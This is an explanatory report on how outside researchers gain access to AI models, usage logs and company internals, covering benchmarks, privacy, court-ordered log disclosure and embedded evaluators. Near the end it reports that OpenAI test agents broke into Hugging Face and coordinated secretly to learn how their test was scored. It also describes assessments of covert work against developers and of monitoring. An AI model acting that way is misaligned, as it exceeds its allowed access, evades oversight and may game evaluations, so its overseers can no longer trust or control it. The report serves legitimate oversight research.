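The same doubt applies to AI, though an optimist has a better reply. Open and closed language models work in broadly the same way, and the open ones are only a few months behind. Researchers could therefore study open models and apply what they learn to ChatGPT or Claude, and a developer that restricted access to its closed model would prevent very little research. On this argument, the history of social media platforms is irrelevant to AI.

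There is some evidence that findings about open models also apply to closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may be able to find vulnerabilities in closed models by studying similar open ones. Researchers can use the same approach, searching an open model for a flaw with as many queries as their hardware allows and then checking the closed product for it with a few well-chosen prompts. This avoids much of the work of searching the closed product for rare failures at random.

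Failure rates are much less likely to transfer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 46 open-weight and 26 proprietary models as controllers for a care robot. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the open-weight models and 23.7% for the proprietary ones. A researcher who tested only the open-weight models and assumed the others were similar would have overestimated the proprietary models' rate about threefold. But openness may not be the cause of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%, and the study found that a model's release date also mattered.

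Even two models from one company can differ widely. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), found OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b substantially less safe than the company's closed GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out four months later and is more capable, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness either. But someone with access only to gpt-oss-120b would have had a poor idea of how GPT-5.2 behaves.

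Both studies compare overall levels of safety. A more direct test would take one finding about an open model, such as the internal cause of its flattery, and look for the same cause in a closed model. Outsiders would need the developer's help to do this, because they would have to read the closed model's activations. Without that help, they can check whether the closed model also flatters people, but the cause might be different.

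### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

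AISI's estimate from July covers only cyberattack skills. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI regards the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

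Two newer estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones cover later models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks for the date on which a closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an estimate from 2025.

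| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |

The estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the gap is growing. AISI compared its result with its own earlier tests and found that the cyber gap, which had been six to ten months through most of 2025, had narrowed.

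The gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from running private tests through outside hosting companies, as people often do, because those companies' versions of an open model may perform worse. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

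A lag of a few months behind closed models hardly affects research on flattery or bad medical advice, which are common in both old and new models. It affects research on dangerous capabilities far more, because the strongest closed models tend to have them first. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had measured. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

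### The service around the model

Even an open model that exactly matched ChatGPT's model would lack the app's hidden instructions, filters, web search and memory of earlier chats. The suicide hotline banner that the Mount Sinai team tested is part of the ChatGPT Health app, so testing a downloaded model could not have revealed that the banner failed to appear.

The model a company releases for download can differ from the one it runs in its own services. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the news site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta based Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version, on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training because people would run it without the controls in Meta's services. So if the downloaded model refuses a request, Meta's chatbot may not refuse it, or may refuse it for a different reason.

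The absence of these layers is an advantage for many scientific questions. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open models for most research on how language models work, partly because a researcher can run the model on its own. They make an exception for research on how AI affects people and society, which they say should generally study the systems people use.

Some of those systems run on open models. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. DeepSeek was well ahead of any other developer. Studying DeepSeek's models is therefore useful even if the findings don't apply to ChatGPT. But a downloaded model doesn't include any record of other people's conversations with it.

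### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

A developer can't recall the weights it has released, but it can choose not to release those of its next model. In that sense, researchers' access to open weights depends on the developer's goodwill, much as their access to the platforms' free APIs did.

Meta has already changed course twice on publishing model weights. It published the weights of its Llama models and was a vocal advocate of openness. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* notes that Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026, was proprietary from the start. Meta then partly reversed that change. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it published a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Meta announced Muse Spark Open on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The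 Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary. OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. Epoch scores the open model at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Both companies gave researchers a capable model whose internals they could study, while keeping a better one closed.

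Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that a few companies should not control advanced AI. The Indian Express attributes Muse Spark Open to Meta's desire to regain lost ground after Chinese companies became strong in open models. If so, Meta's motive resembles that of the early platforms, which opened their APIs for business reasons. Meta could lose interest in openness once it no longer helps the company compete.

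Researchers depend less on one company's decision than they did with Twitter, because they can choose among several developers. Nobody else could supply tweets when Twitter ended free access, but researchers could still download models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Dawn described France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models, but Meta then released models in August and October, and Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December.

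The Chinese developers may not stay as open or as close to the frontier. Alibaba already offers some models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models as strong as Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because of new defences against distillation (training one model on another's answers) and American limits on advanced chips.

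If developers stopped publishing weights, researchers could keep using the copies they had, but would learn less and less from them about current products. For example, according to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but was 93 days behind.

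## Records of how people use AI systems

Researchers can study how a model responds to a given input by querying it or running its downloaded weights, but they learn little this way about what happens to the people who use it. For example, an outsider can measure how often ChatGPT mishandles messages about suicide by sending it such messages. Learning how many people write to it about suicide requires usage data, the records of what people ask an AI system and what it answers.

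### How common a failure is in real use

A simple formula connects the two kinds of evidence. Sort all conversations into types. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of conversations that are of type *x*, and *h*(*x*) the rate at which the model fails in them. The overall failure rate *R* is

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

with the sum taken over every type *x*. Researchers can estimate *h* by querying the model, but only usage data give *p*.

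Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations with people in crisis and in 0.01% of all others (these numbers are invented). If 1% of conversations are crisis conversations, the overall failure rate *R* is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 3.0 failures per 10,000 conversations. If only 0.1% are, *R* is about 1.2 per 10,000. The model is the same in both cases, so an outsider could not distinguish them through any amount of testing. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the difference is about 18,000 failures a day. The share of crisis conversations also affects what to fix first, because they account for two-thirds of all failures in the first case and one-sixth in the second.

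People's guesses about *p* can be badly wrong. Nicholas (2024) notes in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, that parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge in cheating, but early research found high school students cheating no more than before. He also discusses Google's decision in 2024 to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, shortly after a test found leading chatbots giving wrong polling places and registration rules. The refusals presumably spared some people false information and made it harder for others to find out how to vote. Nobody outside Google can tell which effect was larger without knowing how many people ask Gemini about elections and what they ask.

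Usage data would also improve estimates of *h*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed with medical cases that a measured failure rate can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question. Researchers who could read real messages would not have to guess how patients write.

Even complete logs would leave out much of what happens to users. Nicholas gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an outstanding payment. The sender may be running a scam or trying to avoid an awkward conversation with an associate, and the log looks the same either way. Logs also don't usually show whether a patient followed bad advice. To find out, researchers would have to interview users or link the logs to other records, which would make the privacy problem worse.

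### Private chats and public posts

The comparison with social media is close for research on users. OpenAI holds the records of what people ask ChatGPT and what it answers, much as Facebook held the records of what its users saw and shared. The premise that the company controls researchers' access is strong here, though it is weak for research on a released model's answers.

AI researchers are worse off than social media researchers in one respect, because conversations with chatbots are private. Many social media posts are public, so journalists and scholars could notice a new danger without the company's help. Nicholas mentions the children who ate laundry detergent pods, a fad that spread partly through social media. People could see it happening, and health officials could respond. If a chatbot began recommending something equally dangerous, the public might not hear of it until somebody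 was hurt and the family checked the chat history.

If people are willing to donate their chats, one small advantage is that these are easier to interpret than donated Facebook data. A person who downloads her Facebook data gets her comments but not the posts she was commenting on, because those belong to other people. A chat has only two parties, so a full export of her chatbot history can contain the whole exchange.

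### What the CDT proposed, and what followed

Nicholas found in August 2024 that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. He proposed three ways to change this.

The first was data donation, in which users give researchers their chat histories. A company can help by building an API for donations or by letting users download their chats. Without the company's help, researchers can write a browser extension that copies what a consenting user sees, but they have to repair it whenever the company redesigns its site, and it will not work on a phone app. Donation raises few privacy concerns, but people with the interest and skill to donate may not resemble other users.

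Nicholas's second proposal was for AI companies to publish transparency reports on how often people use their products for medical, financial or election information. Companies already publish such reports on government demands for data and on the posts they remove. AI companies could take questions from outside experts or publish the most common uses they find in their own logs. But a company that chooses both the questions and the method may produce marketing material.

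The third was to give researchers direct access to the logs, with technical protections. This would avoid the skewed samples that donation produces, and companies would not choose what to report. But Nicholas was unsure whether any protection was good enough, and recommended pilot programmes rather than general access. He also expected companies to resist, because competitors can train models on chat logs. A team at Berkeley had trained a model, Vicuna, on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300, and claimed that it reached roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

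Of the three proposals, the transparency report has come closest to happening, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published large usage studies in 2025. There is less evidence of progress on donation. In 2024, ChatGPT was the only one of the five chatbots Nicholas checked that let users download their chats, and no company offered an API for donating them. Researchers have worked on donation for longer in social media, but *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the process even there as fragmented. Direct access does not seem to be routine either. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, says that without public collections of donated chats such information would be "locked inside for-profit companies".

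### Studies that only the company can run

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of how people use a chatbot. It reports that by July 2025 some 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The team drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. After software removed personal details, a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context. No member of the team read any users' messages.

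Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, or about 50 million a day at June 2025 volumes. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders, based on posts and articles in which people described how they used AI, had put therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues reply that such sources are unrepresentative. They are probably right, since people are more likely to write a post about an AI companion than about an email they had it correct. But OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and outsiders cannot draw their own sample to check it.

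The published categories don't give the *p* in the example above, because none of the 24 is for people in crisis. A message about suicide might count as personal reflection, health and self-care, or something else. The sample also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, banned accounts, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. OpenAI had good reasons for most of these exclusions. But many researchers worry about teenagers, and people may well be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about a recipe. If so, the study would underestimate the share of crisis conversations even with a perfect classifier.

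Anthropic's study, by Handa and colleagues, used a similar method. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Anthropic's Clio system automatically sorted large collections of Claude conversations into thousands of topics, and staff checked its work on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random. About a third of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. The denominators differ because Anthropic counted only conversations that might involve a work task, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users. A researcher therefore can't apply *p* from one company's study to another company's chatbot.

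These figures also do not cover all use of a company's models. The ChatGPT study excludes business accounts and the API. Within ChatGPT, the share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to about 5% in a year, and the team suggests that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. There may be no central record of how people use models that they download and run themselves.

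OpenAI published most of the instructions it gave the classifying model, compared the model's decisions with those of human readers on public conversations, and released the classifications of 100,000 of those conversations. Outsiders can use this material to judge whether the classifier sorts messages sensibly, but not whether 1.9% is the right figure for ChatGPT.

### WildChat

The public conversations came from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection that researchers built without OpenAI's logs. They set up two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and connected them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. In return for free use, visitors agreed to let the team collect their conversations, then confirmed in a second window that the team could publish them. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered just over a million conversations in 68 languages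 from about 205,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection).

Anyone can reanalyse these records, and many researchers have. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, looks for failures in 100,000 of the English conversations. A team with access to private logs can also use WildChat to make part of its work public. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeats the analysis on a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations.

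WildChat is a much weaker source for *p*. Its users found a free chatbot on a site for AI developers or through a Reddit link, and did not mind having their conversations published. They needed no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. Two automated filters together flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users may have been poor, living in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or eager to test the model's limits, but still calls WildChat "likely the best public dataset that exists".

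The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the filter. Each filter flagged between 6% and 8% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand some of the messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that each filter misses many toxic messages. OpenAI's classifier may also have blind spots, which outsiders can look for only in WildChat's messages.

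Some of the traffic in the larger release may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and uses only data from before September 2024. It also drops 677,000 conversations from addresses that several people probably shared. Since WildChat's visitors used a plain window connected to the API, the records can't show how people behave in the ChatGPT app, which has memory and hidden instructions.

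The team also had to pay for every request its visitors made, and it suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 to save money. A project that collects donated chats people have already had would avoid this cost and show how people use the real product.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a woman never gives a chatbot her name but mentions that she teaches at a secondary school in a town of 20,000 people, has twins, and is on leave for cancer treatment. The town might have 100 secondary school teachers. Two or three of them might have twins, and probably only one of those is on leave for cancer treatment. A colleague who read the conversation would recognise her and learn whatever else she had told the chatbot. Software that removes names, phone numbers and email addresses would leave all these details in the record.

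The risk grows when someone can link several conversations to the same person, because each adds details. WildChat replaces each IP address with a hash, a code that hides the address but stays the same whenever that address appears. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link one person's chats using these hashes and details of the user's browser. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* has since linked chats that probably came from the same user, even across different addresses. It did not try to identify the users, but someone less scrupulous could. Zhao and colleagues also claim that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual. This is too confident, because they consider the address and location but not what people write about themselves.

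How often people disclose personal information to chatbots in ordinary use is uncertain. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, warns that the way WildChat was collected may have encouraged people to use the chatbot for sensitive or forbidden tasks. But WildChat's users had twice agreed to publication, and people who believe that nobody else will read their chats may reveal more.

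### Aggregation, secure rooms and consent

One protection is to release only totals. The ChatGPT study applied this strictly when it compared usage with people's jobs. An outside vendor matched about 130,000 users' accounts to their occupations and education, and released no figure for a group of fewer than 100 people. If 99 of the users had been anaesthetists, the study would have had to leave them out or count them in a broader group such as medical professionals. A company can also add random noise to its totals, a technique called differential privacy. The noise hides whether any particular person is included in a count as small as three, but hardly affects a count of 10,000.

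These rules protect people well, but they hide rare events, which safety researchers are often looking for. If a chatbot gave the same deadly advice to 40 people, a 100-user threshold would keep it out of the results. Totals also cover only what somebody thought to count beforehand.

A secure room, often called a data clean room, is a controlled computer system where researchers can investigate new questions using detailed records but take away only approved results. In the ChatGPT study, every query that used the employment data needed approval from six co-authors and the data partner. None of the researchers saw an individual's employment record, and the vendor deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI has therefore already used a secure room, but for its own study rather than to let outsiders analyse chats.

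If outsiders can query records of AI use, someone has to approve their queries. If the AI company does this, it can refuse a project that might embarrass it. Nicholas proposes using neutral third parties instead. Boutopoulou reports a similar recommendation for British social media research, where an independent body would act as an intermediary between platforms and researchers. It would be harder to let researchers read the conversations themselves, because a researcher who recognises somebody will still remember it afterwards.

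Consent lets users decide whether to take the risk of sharing a conversation, but it doesn't make the conversation less revealing or protect other people mentioned in it. A man who asks for advice about his wife's depression can agree to publish his words without her consent. Withdrawing consent is also difficult once a dataset is public. WildChat's creators remove conversations on request, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* requires anyone who uses its data to fetch the text from the official WildChat release, but people who downloaded an older copy still have the deleted chats.

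A secure room run by someone other than the developer looks like the best of these options for estimating *p*, because researchers there can use a random sample and need to take away only counts. Donated chats are better suited to close reading, where a skewed sample matters less.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

A copyright lawsuit has tested whether an AI company can hand over chat logs on a large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. In May 2024, the Times and other news organisations asked for logs related to their articles, as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. American lawsuits allow such requests during discovery, a stage before trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other.

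OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, so it could not simply search them all for the newspaper's name. The two sides negotiated over a sample instead. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million, but settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. By late October 2025, OpenAI had spent two and a half months processing the sample and removing personal details.

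The publishers then demanded the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant conversations, and in a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding them by searching for sequences of words that matched the articles. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She held that OpenAI had not explained why it was not enough to remove personal details and rely on an existing court order restricting who could see the evidence. She also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which a court had ordered the company to produce a sample of 5 million records.

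OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that the Times was demanding "20 million of your private ChatGPT conversations". In a formal objection on 24 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that people use ChatGPT for intimate letters, immigration questions and personal finances, and that the conversations belonged to millions of people with no part in the lawsuit. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI added that the Anthropic case was different because Anthropic had volunteered its sample. In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk.

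District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, and that logs without copied text were still relevant because they might support OpenAI's defence. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

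The case is good evidence that the practical obstacles are manageable. Within months, OpenAI drew a random sample of consumer chats, removed personal details and gave outsiders restricted access. Such a sample would contain about 100 examples of anything that happens in one conversation in 200,000, enough for researchers to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10%. A sample of one million would give the same precision for something that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

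It is much weaker evidence that such sharing is safe. Nobody has published a test of whether outsiders could identify people in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI's objection cites a law review article on the "surprising failure of anonymization". The users did not consent to the transfer, and many of them probably don't know whether their chats were in the sample. Their protection comes largely from the court's power over a small number of lawyers and technical consultants, who may not publish what they read. Academic researchers would need to face comparable penalties for misuse but, unlike the lawyers, be free to publish their findings.

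Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. OpenAI says it is developing encryption that would make users' conversations unreadable to anyone else, including OpenAI, with automated systems to detect safety problems. The encryption would protect users from courts, hackers and OpenAI's staff. It could also leave researchers with no stored conversations to request, so they would depend on whatever the automated systems counted and on chats that users chose to donate.

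## Access that the company can withdraw

Most of the access described so far is revocable, meaning that someone can end it without the researcher's consent and without breaking a law or contract. How much this matters depends on who can end it, how much notice they have to give, and what remedy the researcher has afterwards.

Downloaded weights do well on all three counts, since even a developer with grounds to end a researcher's licence might have to go to court to make her delete the files. An ordinary account with a closed model is much less secure. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* allow the company to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal only to OpenAI itself.

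Sudden loss of access hurts long studies most. The Mount Sinai team collected its 960 answers from ChatGPT Health in about three days, so OpenAI would have had to act within that time to stop it. A team that wants to repeat a test every month for three years needs its account to last for all 36 rounds. If the chance of losing the account were 2% a month (an invented figure), the team would have about a 48% chance of finishing.

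### A company that sells access

The second premise of the argument for expecting a repeat was that research findings can harm a company more than they help it. Facebook and Twitter lost very little revenue when they cut academics off, but an AI developer charges researchers to use the same API as its business customers. To close that API to researchers in general, it would first have to work out which of its customers are researchers.

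The developer also wants to know about flaws. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An outsider who finds and reports a flaw using her own account saves the company some of that work.

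These incentives protect researchers as a group much better than any one researcher. Suppose a researcher spends $300 on queries, and her paper will cost the developer $20,000 in staff time and lost sales. The developer would be foolish to close its API to prevent the paper, because it would lose all its other customers. But if it closed only her account, it would lose $300 and whatever her findings are worth to its engineers. A developer can also get most of the benefit of her findings from a private report, and most of the embarrassment comes from publication, so it has a reason to prefer researchers who work on its terms.

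If this is right, AI developers are less likely than platforms to close access to everyone, and more likely to exclude particular people, sell different versions to different customers, and keep lists of approved users. This is an inference from incentives, and the companies have not sold these models long enough to test it properly. Twitter's history is a reason for caution, because it also sold its data and still set prices that most academics could not pay. An AI developer that came to depend on a few large corporate customers could do the same.

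The companies' conduct so far fits this inference. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to selected organisations as Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, went to about 200 organisations that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing, its closed programme for cybersecurity research. Anthropic had security reasons for these limits, so they don't show hostility to research. But outsiders still need Anthropic's approval to test what the model can do without those safeguards.

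### What the academic programmes promise

AI developers also run programmes that give academics free credits or accounts, much as Twitter's academic track gave scholars extra data. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of 15 access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. It excluded three because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages offered cloud computing without mentioning AI. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the remaining ten, and universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the other four.

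Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last. Three offered a year, and Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists offered a year as standard and about six months for high-risk work. A researcher with a fixed term knows when she will have to worry about access again. But many research projects last longer than a year, and a company can decline to renew access without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

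Seven of the ten programmes reported no measure of whether recipients used their access or what they achieved with it. One of the other three, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, gave only general figures on the use of ChatGPT in science, so a stricter count would be eight. If a company publishes only the number of awards it has made, outsiders can't tell how many recipients can still do their research.

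Across the ten programmes, both rounds of coding found only three hidden requirements that just a researcher's university could meet, though Lavinda had expected many. But between five and seven programmes, depending on the round, did not specify who would be responsible for how the access was used after an award.

An AI model assisted with both rounds of coding, so the rounds could agree because the model made the same mistake twice. The rounds agreed perfectly on duration, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.275 for whether a recipient could start work without further approval from her institution (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Public terms may also differ from what a company tells recipients privately.

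The study also followed one award to an American university. Lavinda had received a workspace for 25 people, but the university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether her group could use the workspace, received an automated ticket, and heard nothing more in the next 18 days. This is a single case, and she was both applicant and author, but it shows that a researcher with the company's permission may still lack her employer's.

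The study's main limitation here is that most of these programmes help scientists use AI rather than study it. Anthropic has little to fear from a chemist who uses Claude to analyse public datasets, so its generosity to her is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who tests Claude for dangerous behaviour. The two programmes closest to such testing are OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which specifies a one-year term, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which specifies none.

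### Meta's 2020 election study

Researchers can't answer some questions with credits alone, because only people inside the company can see the relevant records. A company can invite outsiders in to study these questions. The most ambitious example from social media is the study of the 2020 American election that Meta carried out with 17 academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Meta's researchers handled the raw data, and the academics had the final say over what the papers concluded. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, almost three years after the election.

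Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for future collaborations. The academics had to rely on Meta's staff to learn what data the company had and how its systems worked.

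In one experiment, some Facebook users saw the newest posts first for three months, while a control group kept the usual feed, ranked by Facebook's algorithm. The researchers found that the newest-first feed had little effect on political attitudes but showed people more material from untrustworthy sources. After the election in November, however, Facebook had introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that these measures had reduced the misinformation in the control group's feed, and that the study's conclusions did not account for this. Readers might therefore have thought that Facebook's usual algorithm protected people from misinformation, when the experiment had tested an unusually restrictive version of that algorithm.

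Facebook could alter the feed during the experiment, and readers had no independent record of what had changed. This is a problem even if the company did not make the changes to make itself look good. It had good reasons to act after the election, and it had publicly acknowledged some of the measures. An AI developer can also alter a model while outsiders are evaluating it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

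In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to examine what the agents had done. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

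No outsider could have learned this from any number of queries to a released model. The report is also hard to see as publicity for OpenAI, so the case counts against the view that companies admit outsiders only when they expect praise.

METR's investigation at OpenAI is weaker evidence about how a company behaves when it could keep a problem to itself. OpenAI could not have hidden the incident, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, before METR's report. Meta's election study began without an incident of this kind, but Meta also had to repair its reputation after Cambridge Analytica. In both cases the company decided whether outsiders would see its records. METR has since begun to investigate similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

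### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to a more lasting arrangement, in which embedded evaluators from outside would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies joined others in signing a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors or evaluators.

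Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Apollo points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A dangerous model might do harm long before that, while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, which supports Apollo's argument.

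Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company, but an evaluator without equity could still soften its findings to protect a valuable partnership. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

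OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company chose four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
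| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Two planned assessments, with METR setting priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |

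Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developer wants. Access to a training run can include versions of the model saved at different points in training, which customers don't see.

Apollo's researchers have much deeper access than an ordinary account provides, but less than an employee has. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically difficult, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

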